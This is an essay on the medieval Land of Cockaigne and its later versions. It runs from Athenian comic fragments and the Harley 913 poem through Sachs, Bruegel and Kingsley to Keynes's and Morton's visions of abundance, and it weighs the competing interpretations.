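# The Land of Cockaigne as a Picture of Utopian Abundance

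## The medieval land of plenty and its texts

Cockaigne is an imaginary country of late medieval Europe where food arrives already cooked, often moving by itself, and nobody works for it. Wine runs in the rivers, people can eat the houses, the weather is mild and sex is easy to come by. Poets wrote about it in Latin, French, English and Dutch, Pieter Bruegel the Elder painted it in 1567, and modern writers on work and technology still use it as a simple picture of a world without want. No single author invented it, and most tellers kept the ready-cooked food but changed the rest to suit themselves. It therefore helps to take the texts one at a time before asking whether the idea behind them is naive, and if so, about what.

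The English name has had many spellings, including Cokaygne and Cockayne. In French the land is Cocagne, in Italian Cuccagna, and in Spanish Cucaña or Jauja, the latter also a real place, a rich mining district in the Andes. Germans call it Schlaraffenland, roughly "land of idlers". The Dutch call it Luilekkerland, "lazy, delicious land", though an older Dutch form, Cockaengen, is plainly the same word as the English one. The English word's origin is uncertain. One guess traces it through a French phrase for a land of plenty to the name of a small sweet cake that traders sold to children at fairs. It is unrelated to "cocaine", which a chemist named after the coca plant in 1860.

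### Greek forerunners

The joke about food that serves itself is far older than the name Cockaigne. Comic playwrights in Athens used it regularly in the fifth century BC, and their lines survive because Athenaeus quoted them in *The Deipnosophistae* (Loeb edition, 1929), a huge book of table talk from around AD 200. Servants have just carried in the dinner, and slavery is the main subject from there to the end of the sixth book, some twenty-five chapters that Occhipinti examines in *Athenaeus' Sixth Book on Greek and Roman Slavery*. A guest named Democritus recites the lines from the comedies as evidence that people in primitive times managed without slaves.

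The most important fragment comes from Crates's *Beasts*. Two characters are discussing a future in which nobody may own a slave. One asks whether an old man must then wait on himself, and the other says no, because the household goods will walk. The table will set itself when he calls it, the trough will knead, the ladle will pour, and the cup will go and wash itself. The fish will object that it is done on only one side, and will be told to turn over and baste itself with oil and salt. The first character then adds that warm sea water will flow into every man's basin and call out when it is time to stop it, and that the sponge and sandals will come by themselves. In a footnote, the Loeb editor calls the passage "a prophecy of the electric age!"

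Crates begins with household chores such as kneading, pouring and washing up, and assigns each one to a tool. Most of the other playwrights whom Athenaeus quotes are less careful, and in their plays the food simply appears. Telecleides describes torrents of wine, loaves and barley-cakes that fight to get into men's mouths, and roast thrushes that fly down the gullet. Pherecrates, in *The Miners*, sets the feast in the underworld, where twice as much food appears whenever one of the dead has eaten. In another play he asks what need anyone will have of ploughmen, yoke-makers or coppersmiths once black broth flows over the crossroads.

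Democritus concludes that if things were really like that, we would have no need of servants, but two of his own quotations complicate this. In the 1929 translation of Telecleides, slaves play dice with slices of tripe, which weakens his argument unless the Greek word is read in its other sense, "children". In the underworld of Pherecrates, roast birds beg the diners to swallow them, but young girls in silk shawls still pour the wine. Pherecrates had thought of a way to do without cooks, but he seems not to have considered that pouring wine was also work.

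Medieval poets need not have known any of this. Wessex Parallel WebTexts' *The Land of Cockaygne*, an online edition from the University of Southampton, traces the classical strand in the tradition to Lucian's *True History*, a Greek work of the second century AD about a comic paradise of food, drink and loose women. The Athenian fragments are about six centuries older than Lucian. There may be a line of descent, but people have been hungry in most centuries and could easily have come up with the idea of a bird that arrives roasted more than once.

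### The abbot and the sleeper

The name first appears in a drinking song, number 222 in the Carmina Burana, a collection of mostly Latin songs compiled around 1230 in Bavaria or Austria. Wessex Parallel WebTexts dates the song to the twelfth century. In Kline's translation, *Carmina Burana* (2008), the speaker introduces himself as the abbot of Cockaigne. His council consists of drinkers, and he most wants to belong among the gamblers. Anyone who looks for him in the tavern at dawn will have lost his clothes by vespers, the evening service, and will be wailing at Lady Luck.

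In this song, Cockaigne is a parody of a monastery, where men play dice instead of praying and win the clothes off one another. The song describes neither a country nor any abundance. Scholars call this kind of writing goliardic verse, Latin poetry about wine, gambling and love that often parodies religious life. As far as the written record goes, then, the name began as a joke among people who knew Latin and lived by the church's timetable.

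The earliest known description of the country itself is in the Old French *Fabliau de Cocagne*, from about 1250 (a fabliau is a short comic tale in verse). *In the land of Cockaigne*, a page by the Swiss food museum Alimentarium, calls it the first known text, which is true of the land but not of the name. Only 58 of its 188 lines are about food, fewer than readers of the later tradition might expect. The rest describe an unending month of May, a fountain that restores youth, money that never runs out, and sex without law or shame.

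In the poem, the walls of the houses are barbel, salmon and shad, the beams are sturgeon and the roofs are bacon. Geese roast in the street, turning themselves and basting themselves with white garlic sauce. Hot custard rains down three days a week, and nobody, "hairy or bald", turns away from it. A river runs half with red wine and half with white. The red is as good as the best of Beaune, and the white matches the finest from Auxerre, La Rochelle or Tonnerre. These names suggest that the poet had drunk good wine or at least heard it discussed. Alimentarium observes that bread, beer, vegetables and soup are all missing. Those were everyday fare, whereas the poem is full of feast-day food such as bacon, sausage and ham, in larger quantities than any real feast provided.

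The fabliau's best-known idea is that people are paid for sleeping. *Poor Man's Heaven*, an article on the site of the Bristol Radical History Group, quotes it as "Those who sleep the longest earn the most here." Wages are odd in a country where custard falls from the sky, and a poet who wanted only to imagine the end of shortage had no use for them. This poet kept wages but reversed the rule for paying them, so the joke must be aimed at the connection between toil and reward. Alimentarium reads the whole poem partly as a protest against a Church and new secular authorities who preached fasting and condemned gluttony. The line about sleep fits that reading better than it fits a simple dream of full stomachs.

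Later tellers could be careless about keeping the inhabitants idle. In Boccaccio's *Decameron*, a century later, the people of the happy land live on a mountain of grated Parmesan and do nothing except make macaroni and ravioli, cook them in capon broth and roll them downhill to whoever is waiting. A goose there costs a farthing, with a gosling included, so presumably someone also works selling them.

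### The poem in Harley 913

The fullest and strangest of the early versions is the English poem *The Land of Cokaygne*, which is about 190 lines long and survives in a single copy, in the British Library's manuscript Harley 913. *The Land of Cokaygne: Three Notes on the Latin Background* (2013) reports that most recent scholars agree that scribes in Ireland produced the manuscript around 1330, with one scribe copying most of it. The copy is not the author's own, so the poem is older than the manuscript, though nobody can say by how much. An earlier generation of scholars dated the poem to the second half of the thirteenth century, and the *Three Notes* finds no reason to dismiss that date. If the early dating is right, the poem is nearly contemporary with the French fabliau.

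The poet places Cockaigne far out to sea, west of Spain, and says it is better than Paradise. In the prose translation in *Anglo-Irish poems of the Middle Ages*, from the Corpus of Electronic Texts (CELT) at Cork, Paradise has nothing but grass, flowers and green branches, with fruit to eat and water to drink. It has no hall and nowhere to sit, and the only people there are Elijah and Enoch, whom God took up alive in the Bible and who wander about desolately. Medieval geographers often located the earthly Paradise in the far east, so the poet has put Cockaigne at the opposite end of the world.

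The poem then lists what Cockaigne lacks. It has no night, quarrels, death, anger or blindness, and no fleas, hail or snails. More surprisingly, it has no horses, cows, sheep, pigs or goats, although its walls are made of meat pies. The poet has kept the meat but removed the farm and the people who got up at dawn to feed the animals. The rivers run with oil, milk, honey and wine, and water is good only for washing and looking at.

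The poem then describes an abbey of white and grey monks. Its walls are pies of meat and fish, its shingles are wheat cakes and its pegs are fat sausages. Anyone may eat them "as by right and not wrongfully", since young and old, meek and fierce hold everything in common. In the meadow stands a tree with ginger roots, cinnamon bark and cloves for fruit. Four springs of balm, medicine and spiced wine run over gold and gems. The Wicked Age's *The Land of Cokaygne*, a translation in an online collection of Middle English complaint literature, notes that twelve of the fourteen stones the poet names seem to match those of the Heavenly Jerusalem in the Book of Revelation. Roasted geese fly in on the spit, bringing garlic and crying that they are hot. Larks, stewed and dusted with clove, come down into people's mouths.

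Up to this point, an English reader of 1330 who knew the French version would have recognised most of it, but the monks' activities that follow are new. At mass the glass windows turn to crystal to give the monks more light, then back to glass when they put their books away. After dinner the young monks go out and fly faster than any hawk, with their sleeves and hoods flapping. The abbot watches with pleasure and calls them down to evensong, but they fly further off. He then takes a young woman from the crowd and beats on her bare buttocks like a drum, and the monks come down, slap her too and go home meekly to drink. There is a nunnery nearby on a river of milk. On hot days the young nuns row out and swim naked, and the monks swoop down, carry off one each and teach them a prayer "with legs uplifted". A monk who makes a good stallion gets twelve wives a year, and the one who sleeps best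 may hope to become abbot.

That last promise moves the French fabliau's joke about wages into an abbey, where the sleeper gets promotion instead of money. Both poets give the reward for effort to a man who makes none. The women fare less well, and the poem treats them as part of the abbey's provisions, like the sausages. The nuns get their swim, but the poet calls them the monks' prey, and the girl in the crowd has no say in anything.

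The poem ends by saying that whoever wants to reach Cockaigne must do penance by wading up to the chin in pig's dung for seven years. The poet wishes his listeners, "virtuous and noble" gentlemen, the luck to perform this penance before they die, and closes with an amen. He did not expect them to try to sail there.

### Satire on monks, parody, or a poor man's wish

The Wicked Age reads the poem as increasingly savage satire. On this view, the author was a friar, perhaps a Franciscan in Kildare, and the targets were cloistered monks, perhaps the Cistercians of the same district. The Cistercians were required to live in poverty, austerity and obedience and were forbidden meat, and the monks of Cockaigne break all these rules. Friars begged and preached in the towns while monks lived enclosed on landed endowments, so rivalry between them could have motivated the satire.

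The motive is uncertain because it depends on the manuscript being a Franciscan's book, and the evidence for that is thin. Wessex Parallel WebTexts notes that the volume is scruffy and measures less than six inches by four, the right size for a friar who travelled on foot, and that it includes a poem by one Friar Michael of Kildare. But Neil Cartlidge went through the contents in 2003 and found, as the *Three Notes* reports, that very few of the many Latin pieces are certainly Franciscan or certainly Irish. The manuscript may have been copied in Kildare, Waterford or somewhere else. If a friar did put the book together, he was willing to include satire of friars. Another poem in it mocks Saint Francis for his following of sturdy beggars and accuses white-caped friars of stealing the brushes that churches used for holy water.

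Veldhoen (2014), in *Shaping idealisms*, also rejects the satirical reading, because satire castigates real faults and no real monk flew away from evensong. Veldhoen instead proposes parody, in the Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin's sense of taking over someone else's solemn language and playing with it. Readers need to know how monks lived and talked to recognise what the poet is playing with. Monks called contemplation *volare ad Deum*, flying to God, and in Cockaigne they fly. They also called the cloister a paradise. Someone woke them in the morning by beating on a wooden board with both hands, a custom that the scholar P. L. Henry recognised behind the abbot's drumming, though Henry counted it as satire. The manuscript contains similar pieces, including a mass for drinkers and an office of the Seven Sleepers.

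Some of these readings are more convincing than others. Those of the flying and the board are hard to dismiss, since without them the scene is merely bizarre. The reading of the windows is weaker. Veldhoen connects them with a prayer for illumination, quoted from schoolday memory. Veldhoen also finds a model for the poem's opening in an Irish chronicle, the *Lebor Gabála Érenn*, which likens Ireland to Paradise because it has no snakes. This would make Cockaigne a joke about Ireland as well, though the chronicler mentions wolves and the poet does not. The most strained reading is that the scene with the nuns parodies confession, with the twelve wives standing for a priest's twelve monthly visits to a convent, since the scene loses nothing without it.

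Still, the general case is good, and the manuscript offers a way to check it. The poem that mocks the friars also hails "holy monks with your tankards", full of ale and wine late and early, and makes a sly remark about nuns who lose their virginity. Satire on the cloister in this book names the vice and jeers at it. In *The Land of Cokaygne*, by contrast, the abbot and his monks are delighted with how the monks live, and the poet apparently wants to join them. A monk could have enjoyed the poem. Some of its first readers may well have been scornful of monks and laughed for that reason, but readers didn't need to share that scorn to find it funny.

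The third reading, the most familiar one outside universities, is that Cockaigne was the medieval peasant's dream. *Poor Man's Heaven* gives a sympathetic version, in which the poor, who lived with exploitation and suffering, imagined a land where everything was reversed and the rich could not get in. The historian A. L. Morton gave this view its political form. The reading is plausible because food shortages were real and the poor suffered most from them. Veldhoen accepts that it may suit related texts in other languages but doubts that it explains anything in this poem.

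The clerical setting lends considerable support to that doubt. Of the three early texts, one is a Latin song by a fictional abbot, and another is in a largely Latin manuscript and centres on the daily routine of a monastery. Even the line about holding everything in common, which sounds like a peasant programme, matches the rule in any monastery, where all property belonged to the house. The poet only improved the food. However, Wessex Parallel WebTexts points out that the two abbeys appear in the English poem but not in the surviving French or Dutch ones. The monks therefore seem to be a cleric's addition to a stock of edible houses and willing geese that was already in circulation. That stock may have come from peasants, but they left no versions of their own, and the people who wrote it down knew Latin and Burgundy wine. The evidence shows at most that Cockaigne was a dream about what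 peasants lacked, not whether peasants were the ones who dreamed it.

Real hunger appears in Harley 913 a few pieces away from the Cockaigne poem. Friar Michael's song describes a poor man, dried up like a tree, who begs for charity at a rich man's door and is told he may go to the devil. The friar warns the rich man that if the beggar dies, he will answer for the death even though he never wounded him.

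## How Cockaigne became a warning against idleness

The thirteenth-century poets laughed at Cockaigne and seem not to have disapproved of people who wanted to live there. Around 1500, German writers became more critical of such people. They kept the roast birds and edible houses but filled the country with fools and layabouts, and some added a moral at the end.

### Brant and Sachs

The name Schlaraffenland first appears in Sebastian Brant's *Ship of Fools*, a long satirical poem published in Basel in 1494 that describes the kinds of fool one by one. Van Well (2022), in *Teutscher Virgilius oder geistloser Vielschreiber*, finds that the poem already includes the roast pigeon flying down from heaven into an open mouth. Brant says little else about Schlaraffenland, which his ship passes through on the way to Narragonia, the land of fools.

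Hans Sachs, a Nuremberg shoemaker and poet, gave the full description in 1530 in his 108-line poem *Schlaraffenland*. The country lies three miles beyond Christmas, and visitors must eat through a mountain of millet porridge three miles thick to enter. Inside, the fences are fried sausages and the wells run with Malmsey, a sweet wine. The pigs walk around already roasted, each with a knife in its back, which diners use to cut a slice and then return.

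The customs of the country come next. The slowest runner wins the race, and the archer who shoots furthest from the target takes the prize. Sleepers earn two pfennigs an hour. A gambler who loses his money gets back twice as much, and if a debtor puts off paying for a year, his creditor pays him. A fart earns one small coin, and three belches earn a large silver one. A big lie earns a crown, but a man who uses his reason loses all his friends, and anyone who likes working with his hands may not come in.

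The jokes about races, debts and wages are funny only to someone who knows the real rules, such as that the first runner should win. A lazy apprentice who enjoys them is therefore reminded of the rules he has been breaking. But reversing the rules does not in itself condemn idleness. In the French fabliau, the wages paid to sleepers read more like a complaint about work than a defence of it. Sachs says at the end that people in old times invented the country to rebuke the young, who he says are usually lazy and greedy, so that they would pay attention to their work.

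Sachs took most of the poem from an older anonymous song. According to van Well, Sachs cut the sex and added two main passages. In one, peasants grow on trees like plums, and when ripe, each drops into a pair of boots, a detail that may reflect Sachs's own trade as a shoemaker. In the other, the laziest man becomes king, a wild and senseless one becomes a prince, and a man who only eats, drinks and sleeps becomes a count. Van Well regards the criticism of the nobility as marginal and thinks the real targets were idle young people from the middle and lower ranks of the town. The closing lines support this, but if the nobility was a marginal target, it is odd that Sachs wrote a dozen new lines about kings and counts. Van Well also suggests that the peasants grow there to do the work, but the poem doesn't mention them working.

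The poem grew out of a larger change in attitudes, which Van Well connects with the work ethic of monasteries and Protestants, the growth of trading towns, and annoyance at princely courts, some of which really did set up fountains of wine. A Nuremberg craftsman might have associated a river of wine with waste as readily as with relief from thirst.

The moral was easy to change. McGregor, writing for collectors of beer steins, reprints a free English translation from the German by Hans Hinrichs, who said he had removed the vulgarities. He cut the paid farts and the peasants on the trees. But he added old men "mad for wenches" and a lord who has "drunk and whored", and at the end he tells the reader to pray as well as work.

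### Bruegel's three sleepers

Sachs's poem probably inspired a Dutch text about Luilekkerland, which in turn probably suggested the subject to Pieter Bruegel. *An Interpretation of Land of Cockaigne (1567) by Pieter Breugel the Elder* (Frank, 1991) quotes the text's date for the country's discovery as one thousand sugared cakes, five hundred egg tarts and forty-six roast chickens, or 1546. The country lies near the gallows, and anyone who tries to leave will hang. The opening verse calls laziness, greed and gluttony three things worth nothing.

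Bruegel painted his version in 1567, on an oak panel about 52 by 78 centimetres that now hangs in Munich. Three men lie on the ground like the spokes of a wheel, under a tree with a table running round its trunk. They are a peasant with his flail, a soldier whose lance and gauntlet lie unused, and a clerk with an unused book, papers, pen and ink. None of them is eating, though there is food all around them. An opened egg runs past on little legs, a goose lays its neck on a plate, a pig runs by with a knife under its skin, and the fence is made of sausages. On the left, an armoured man waits with his mouth open under a roof of tarts. On the right, a new arrival with a spoon has just eaten his way out of the porridge mountain and is lowering himself by a branch.

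Most museums give the picture a moral reading. The catalogue entry from the painting's owner, the Bayerische Staatsgemäldesammlungen's *The Land of Cockaigne*, identifies its theme as idleness and gluttony in every social class. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *The Land of Cockaigne* finds the same two vices in an engraving after the painting and points to the Dutch verse underneath. Vlaamse Kunstcollectie's *The Land of Cockaigne* prints the whole inscription. The verse describes lazy and greedy farmers, soldiers and clerks who reach Cockaigne and taste everything without working, then mentions sausage fences and roast capons flying by.

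The strength of the verse as evidence depends on when the print was made. The Metropolitan Museum of Art tentatively dates it to after 1570, when Bruegel was dead, and is unsure whether he was involved. Frank dates it to 1567 or 1568 and thinks Bruegel supervised it. The verse is also mild, and without the words "lazy" and "greedy" it could be read as promoting Cockaigne. But other early evidence also supports reading Cockaigne as a warning. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Galle reissued the image with a biblical proverb about a sluggard too tired to lift his hand from the dish to his mouth. In a related print by Peter Baltens, an older colleague of Bruegel's, the man coming out of the porridge looks ill.

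Frank also reads the picture politically. In April 1566 some three hundred Netherlandish nobles petitioned the regent, Margaret of Parma, to relax the laws against heresy. One of her counsellors called them *gueux*, beggars, and they adopted the name. Calvinist crowds then smashed images in the churches, the greatest nobles wavered between the rebels and the government, and the revolt collapsed in the spring of 1567. That summer the Duke of Alba arrived with a Spanish army. Frank sees the peasant, soldier and burgher (his name for the clerk) as three spokes of society's wheel, with the goose lying where a fourth should be. He takes the goose to stand for the nobles, because *gueux* sounded like *geus*, which he translates as "goose". The picture would then illustrate the proverb about putting a spoke in the wheel. Frank identifies sixteen proverbs in the picture, including this one, and Bruegel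 had already painted nearly all of them in his *Netherlandish Proverbs*.

The pun is weaker than the argument requires, since the ordinary Dutch word for a goose is *gans*. Frank cites a picture in which a goose representing the rebels gnaws through the ropes binding the Belgian lion, but it dates from 1607. More seriously, nobody seems to be missing from the wheel, because the scholar, soldier and farmer already make up the three traditional orders of medieval society, with the soldier in the nobleman's place.

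The panel is also damaged in front of the armoured man's mouth, where the engravings show a roast bird flying in. Frank thinks the man's helmet is Spanish and that the bird stood for the Flemish delivering themselves, plucked and cooked, to Spain. If so, someone might have scraped it off for safety. The more usual explanation is a careless restorer, though Frank replies that the rest of the panel is in excellent condition. Even if someone removed the bird deliberately, birds flying into mouths were so common in Cockaigne that a painter could have included one without thinking of the Duke of Alba. The art historian Walter Gibson, whom Frank quotes, found no topical allusions in the picture. A viewer in Brussels in 1567 may well have thought of politics when looking at three men asleep beside their tools, but the evidence that Bruegel intended this is weak.

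### Two thieves and a pot of stew

In his short farce *The Land of Jauja*, the Spanish playwright Lope de Rueda took a different view of what was wrong with Cockaigne. The bookseller Juan de Timoneda first printed the farce in Valencia in 1567, two years after Rueda's death, in a collection called *El deleitoso*. Some reference works say it first appeared in 1547, but that date can only be a guess at when Rueda wrote or first performed it.

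Two hungry thieves, Honziguera and Panarizo, are waiting for Mendrugo, a simpleton who passes every day with food for his wife. His name means a crust of stale bread. His wife is in prison for procuring, and he is pleased because he believes she is going to get a bishopric. (Convicted procuresses had to wear a tall paper hat in public, which looked a little like a mitre.) Honziguera offers him something better, the land of Jauja, and the thieves sit him down to listen. People there beat men for working. The trees have trunks of bacon, and the food begs to be eaten. While one thief talks, the other eats from Mendrugo's pot, until it is empty.

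Sachs would have had trouble using Mendrugo as an example of idleness, because he is the only one of the three doing any work. He is carrying dinner to a prisoner, while the thieves are idle and know the stories about Jauja are false. His mistake is to believe them. A Spanish audience had particular reason to see the point, because Pizarro's men had found large stores of food and clothing at the real Jauja in Peru in the 1530s and had brought home stories about it. *A "Disposition to Laziness"* (Johnson, 2025) finds a similar use of Cockaigne in English writing about the Americas. Some writers used it to encourage people to emigrate, and others to ridicule the colonial project as a trick on the credulous.

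### Lubberland and the Doasyoulikes

The English often called Cockaigne Lubberland, after "lubber", a big lazy fellow. In Ben Jonson's *Bartholomew Fair* (1614), a party of Puritans comes to the fair to eat roast pig, but their preacher, Zeal-of-the-Land Busy, tells them to walk straight ahead and look at nothing. One of them, John Littlewit, asks how they will find a pig that way, and whether it will run off the spit into their mouths, as in Lubberland, crying "wee, wee". Busy finds the pig by following the smell. Jonson makes Busy ridiculous, though Busy is the one who preaches against pleasure. He mentions Lubberland in only one sentence, so he must have expected a London audience to know it.

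Joseph Hall, later a bishop, was more severe. In his Latin satire *Mundus alter et idem*, from about 1605, a traveller sails to the unknown southern continent and finds Crapulia, a land of excess with one province for gluttons and another for drunkards. Its name comes from *crapula*, Latin for the sickness that follows heavy drinking. The title means roughly "another world and yet the same", and Hall's southern gluttons are Europeans, placed in a distant land so that he can examine them.

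The harshest version is in Charles Kingsley's children's book *The Water-Babies* (1863), in which a fairy shows two children the history of the Doasyoulikes, who left the country of Hardwork because they wanted to play the Jew's harp all day. They settle in the land of Readymade, where food drops from the trees into their mouths and little roast pigs, which they do not even chase, run about asking people to eat them. Then a volcano erupts and kills two thirds of them. The survivors have forgotten how to farm, so they live on roots and nuts, take to the trees to escape lions, and lose first their manners and then their speech. After thousands of years they have become apes, and a hunter shoots the last one.

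Sachs held that idlers are contemptible, and his idlers come to no harm. Kingsley raised a new objection, that ease makes people unable to do without it. This is a better argument, but it depends on the volcano, because the Doasyoulikes are healthy and content as long as the food keeps falling. They are ruined when the supply fails after they have lost the skills to replace it, and the same argument would apply to a city that depends on water pipes.

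### The tramp, the nursery and the employer

Other versions left out the lesson. The Grimms' collection includes a *Märchen vom Schlaraffenland*. In the translation that accompanies LingQ's *Das Märchen vom Schlaraffenland*, the narrator begins "In the fool-era" and sees Rome hanging by a silk thread and a man without feet outrunning a fast horse. The tale mentions little food besides hot pancakes growing on a lime tree and honey flowing uphill. There is plenty of work, as crows mow a meadow, frogs thresh corn and a plough moves without horse or ox. The tale belongs to an old game of telling impossible lies and expresses no wish for abundance.

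Ludwig Bechstein, another nineteenth-century collector, kept more of the food in his version. Van Well explains that Bechstein followed Sachs's poem but left out whatever might offend, and made the country a place for children to wish for. Sachs had meant the poem to scold the young.

Adults also kept wishing for such a place. In *An Invitation to Lubberland*, a ballad of the late seventeenth century, a ship is ready to carry passengers to a country with hills of sugar candy, where nobody pays rent. "The Big Rock Candy Mountains", which the American singer Harry McClintock recorded in 1928, is a tramp's version, with cigarette trees and hens that lay soft-boiled eggs. Tramps have little to fear there, since the policemen have wooden legs, the dogs have rubber teeth, and a prisoner can walk straight out of the jail. There are no shovels or axes, and the man who invented work has been hanged,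 a punishment that the Dutch text of 1546 reserves for people who try to leave.

Songs like "The Big Rock Candy Mountains" support the historian A. L. Morton's view that ordinary people never shared the moralists' contempt for Cockaigne. But McClintock also published an earlier, coarser version, in which a tramp describes the mountains to a boy to lure him onto the road. The boy ends up footsore and abused and refuses to go any further. It seems tramps could love the story and still use it to trick people, as Rueda's thieves did.

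In "Indolent Others of Cockaigne" (*Critical Historical Studies*, 2026), the historian Andrew Kettler argues that the middle class of the early Industrial Revolution used the image of Cockaigne to claim that workers were lazy and needed the discipline of the factory. This charge grew into a general belief that owners should make the decisions and workers should find their freedom in work. Kettler compares the charge against workers with the equally false charge of laziness against Indigenous peoples.

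The older texts partly support this. Sachs was a master craftsman who wanted young townspeople to get on with their jobs, and Johnson finds English writers between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries using Cockaigne to lament the innate laziness of the masses. Factory employers therefore inherited an accusation that was at least two hundred years old. But many who repeated it were not criticizing workers, or not only workers. Sachs gives his idlers titles of nobility, Bruegel's clerk and soldier are as useless as his peasant, and Hall's gluttons could come from any class that had enough to eat.

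Kingsley fits best because he wrote in the middle of the industrial age and his idlers, the Doasyoulikes, desert a country called Hardwork. When their jaws thicken on a poor diet, he compares them to Irish people who live on potatoes, which is the kind of sneer Kettler describes. But Kingsley was a clergyman, not a factory owner, and much of his book is an attack on a bad employer. The fairy shows the Doasyoulikes to Tom, a chimney sweep whose master beat him and sent him up the flues.

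## Plenty as a serious goal, from Keynes to Bregman

Nobody who told stories about Cockaigne in the Middle Ages had seen a country grow steadily richer. Harvests were good or bad, and a poet of 1250 had no reason to expect that his grandchildren would eat better than he did. Plenty would have taken a miracle. By the twentieth century, people in the industrial countries had experienced several generations of economic growth, and an economist could treat plenty as something that would arrive by a certain date and ask whether people would know what to do with it.

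### Keynes's forecast

The economist John Maynard Keynes first tried out the argument of *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in 1928, in talks to a few small societies, including an essay club at Winchester College. He published the essay in 1930, during the slump, and began by telling his readers that they were suffering from "a bad attack of economic pessimism".

Keynes estimated that between 2000 BC and 1700 the average person in the civilised parts of the world lived at most twice as well in the best periods as in the worst. Since then, he thought, the standard of life in Europe and the United States had risen about fourfold. He credited invention and compound interest, and illustrated compound interest with the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain. Queen Elizabeth invested about £40,000 of her share, and Keynes calculated that at 3¼ per cent a year it would have grown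 into the £4 billion that Britain held abroad in 1930.

Keynes predicted that by 2030 the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high as in 1930. A fourfold rise over a century requires growth of only about 1.4 per cent a year, and an eightfold rise about 2.1 per cent, so the forecast was more plausible than it must have seemed to someone out of work. He expected people to have solved the economic problem by then, or to be close to solving it, if there were no important wars or increase in population. The economic problem was his name for the struggle for subsistence.

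People who are eight times richer may still not have enough, so Keynes divided human needs into two classes. Absolute needs, such as the need for food, are those people feel whatever their neighbours have, while relative needs are those they feel only because satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may have no limit, since they rise as everyone gets richer. But Keynes thought people could satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, and would then prefer to spend their energy on something other than getting richer.

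Keynes never mentions Cockaigne, but he comes closest with the epitaph of an old charwoman, who asks her friends not to mourn because "I'm going to do nothing for ever and ever". Her heaven will have psalms, but she will have nothing to do with the singing. It is Cockaigne without the food, and a woman who had scrubbed floors all her life could reasonably want it. Keynes answered that life would be tolerable only for those who took part in the singing, "and how few of us can sing!" He dreaded the age of leisure because ordinary people would have a few decades to drop habits bred into them over countless generations, and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown.

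Keynes drew his evidence from the rich. He thought the wives of well-to-do men were already breaking down because money had taken away their household tasks and they could find nothing more amusing to do, and that most wealthy people without duties or ties had also failed to live well. This is weak evidence for a forecast about everybody. Many professions in 1930 excluded married women, so a bored wife may have been suffering from a lack of permitted occupations rather than too much money. Keynes himself felt sure that other people would manage better than the rich once they had some practice.

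Keynes's famous fifteen-hour week was a response to this worry about idleness. He thought people would need some work to be contented and should share out whatever remained, and he judged three hours a day "quite enough to satisfy the old Adam in most of us". He did not calculate that the economy of 2030 would need fifteen hours from each worker.

Keynes wrote that people must go on honouring avarice and precaution for at least another hundred years, because these are useful. After that, they could admit that the love of money is a sickness and admire the lilies of the field, which do no work. His argument implies that the kind of moral Hans Sachs attached to Schlaraffenland, which scolded the young, would remain justified until about 2030.

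Keynes's forecast has held up well on income but not on working hours. Despite a world war and a fourfold increase in the world's population, income per person in Britain and the United States is now roughly five or six times what it was in 1930, with a few years of the forecast still to go. Full-time workers in the two countries worked between 45 and 50 hours a week in 1930 and work about 40 now. They also start work later in life and spend longer in retirement, so work has shrunk more as a share of a lifetime than as a share of the week, but the result is not an age of leisure. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* concludes that Keynes was "far off the mark".

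Keynes seems to have been wrong to assume, as Pecchi and Piga summarise his essay in *Revisiting Keynes*, that people would lose the desire to consume for its own sake. People took most of their gains in goods instead of free time. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2025), in *Prosperity & "Utopia"*, holds that no society can be a utopia without growth but doubts that growth is enough. He suspects that it may only bring people to "more sophisticated forms of dissatisfaction".

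### Morton's serfs

Keynes trusted the "strenuous purposeful money-makers" to bring everyone else to abundance. In *The English Utopia* (1952), the Marxist historian A. L. Morton expected socialism to bring abundance, and he claimed the medieval English poem about Cockaigne as a forerunner.

Morton calls Cockaigne "the Utopia of the hard-driven serf". Medieval farming produced so little beyond bare needs, he argues, that even overthrowing the lords would hardly have released serfs from long hours. By the fourteenth century, techniques were improving and serfdom was declining in England, and people who had endured their burden without question began to resent it. The poem came out of this first hope, which was enough for people to imagine such a country but too weak for them to imagine it as more than a fantasy.

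Morton also sees the serf's life reflected in the poem's details. Spices relieved a dull winter diet but cost too much for the poor, so in the poem they grow on a tree. Food comes without "swink", the grinding labour that filled a serf's life. To enter Cockaigne, a lord must spend seven years in pig's dung, which Morton reads as living the life of the most wretched serf.

Morton draws a political conclusion from this: "The classless society is Cokaygne made practical by scientific knowledge." He answers the charge of naivety by arguing that the belief in abundance without soul-destroying toil was correct. Only its expression was naive, because people with medieval tools could picture abundance only as magic.

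This historical explanation fits the dates poorly. The great English peasant rising came in 1381, some fifty years after a scribe copied the poem, and much the same plenty had already appeared in the French fabliau and in Athenian comedy. These earlier versions suggest that the dream did not depend on the particular hopes of fourteenth-century serfs.

The poem's clerical setting is also awkward for Morton. He concedes that the poem is anti-clerical and that its author may have set out to attack abuses, but he thinks the old popular theme "quickly got out of hand" and overwhelmed the satire. Yet the poet who listed galingale and mace on the spice tree had probably been near a well-stocked kitchen or infirmary. Penance was also a priest's business, and the dung works as a joke about it. If the dung stood for serfdom, every serf in England would already have qualified to enter Cockaigne, and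 we might expect the poet to say so.

Morton believes the edible houses and willing geese are older than the monks and popular in origin, and he may still be right. He cites English folk plays in which pigs run about with knives and forks in their backs, along with songs from Tyneside and America, but collectors wrote these down centuries after the poem. He also infers a continuous spoken tradition from Bruegel's running egg and the soft-boiled eggs in "The Big Rock Candy Mountains", though a shared image is weak evidence for one.

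The political claim survives all this, since socialism might provide what Cockaigne promises even if a friar invented the place. But much of Cockaigne may be lost in the process. Morton prefers the American song "Poor Man's Heaven" to "The Big Rock Candy Mountains" because its tramps fight back, breaking open the jail and making a fat millionaire serve them breakfast in bed, but this means that someone in that heaven still has to work.

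Alexandre Cioranescu's 1971 essay *Utopia* argues that an excess of goods is not impossible in theory, and that even a poor man may get a roast lark one day, but that nobody knows of a system in which larks roast themselves and fly into people's mouths. A country that gets its larks any other way needs cooks and a way to decide who cooks. Cioranescu calls Cockaigne a country without law, where government would be useless, and compares utopia to a hive. Morton's classless society would be a hive in this sense, because it has to run farms and factories.

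### Five answers to a bad harvest

In *Utopia and the Ideal Society* (1981), the historian J. C. Davis treats every ideal society as a response to the same problem, that people want more than there is. He classifies the responses into five types: Cockaigne, Arcadia, the perfect moral commonwealth, the millennium and utopia. Claeys (2018) distinguishes the same five in an entry for a dictionary of economics.

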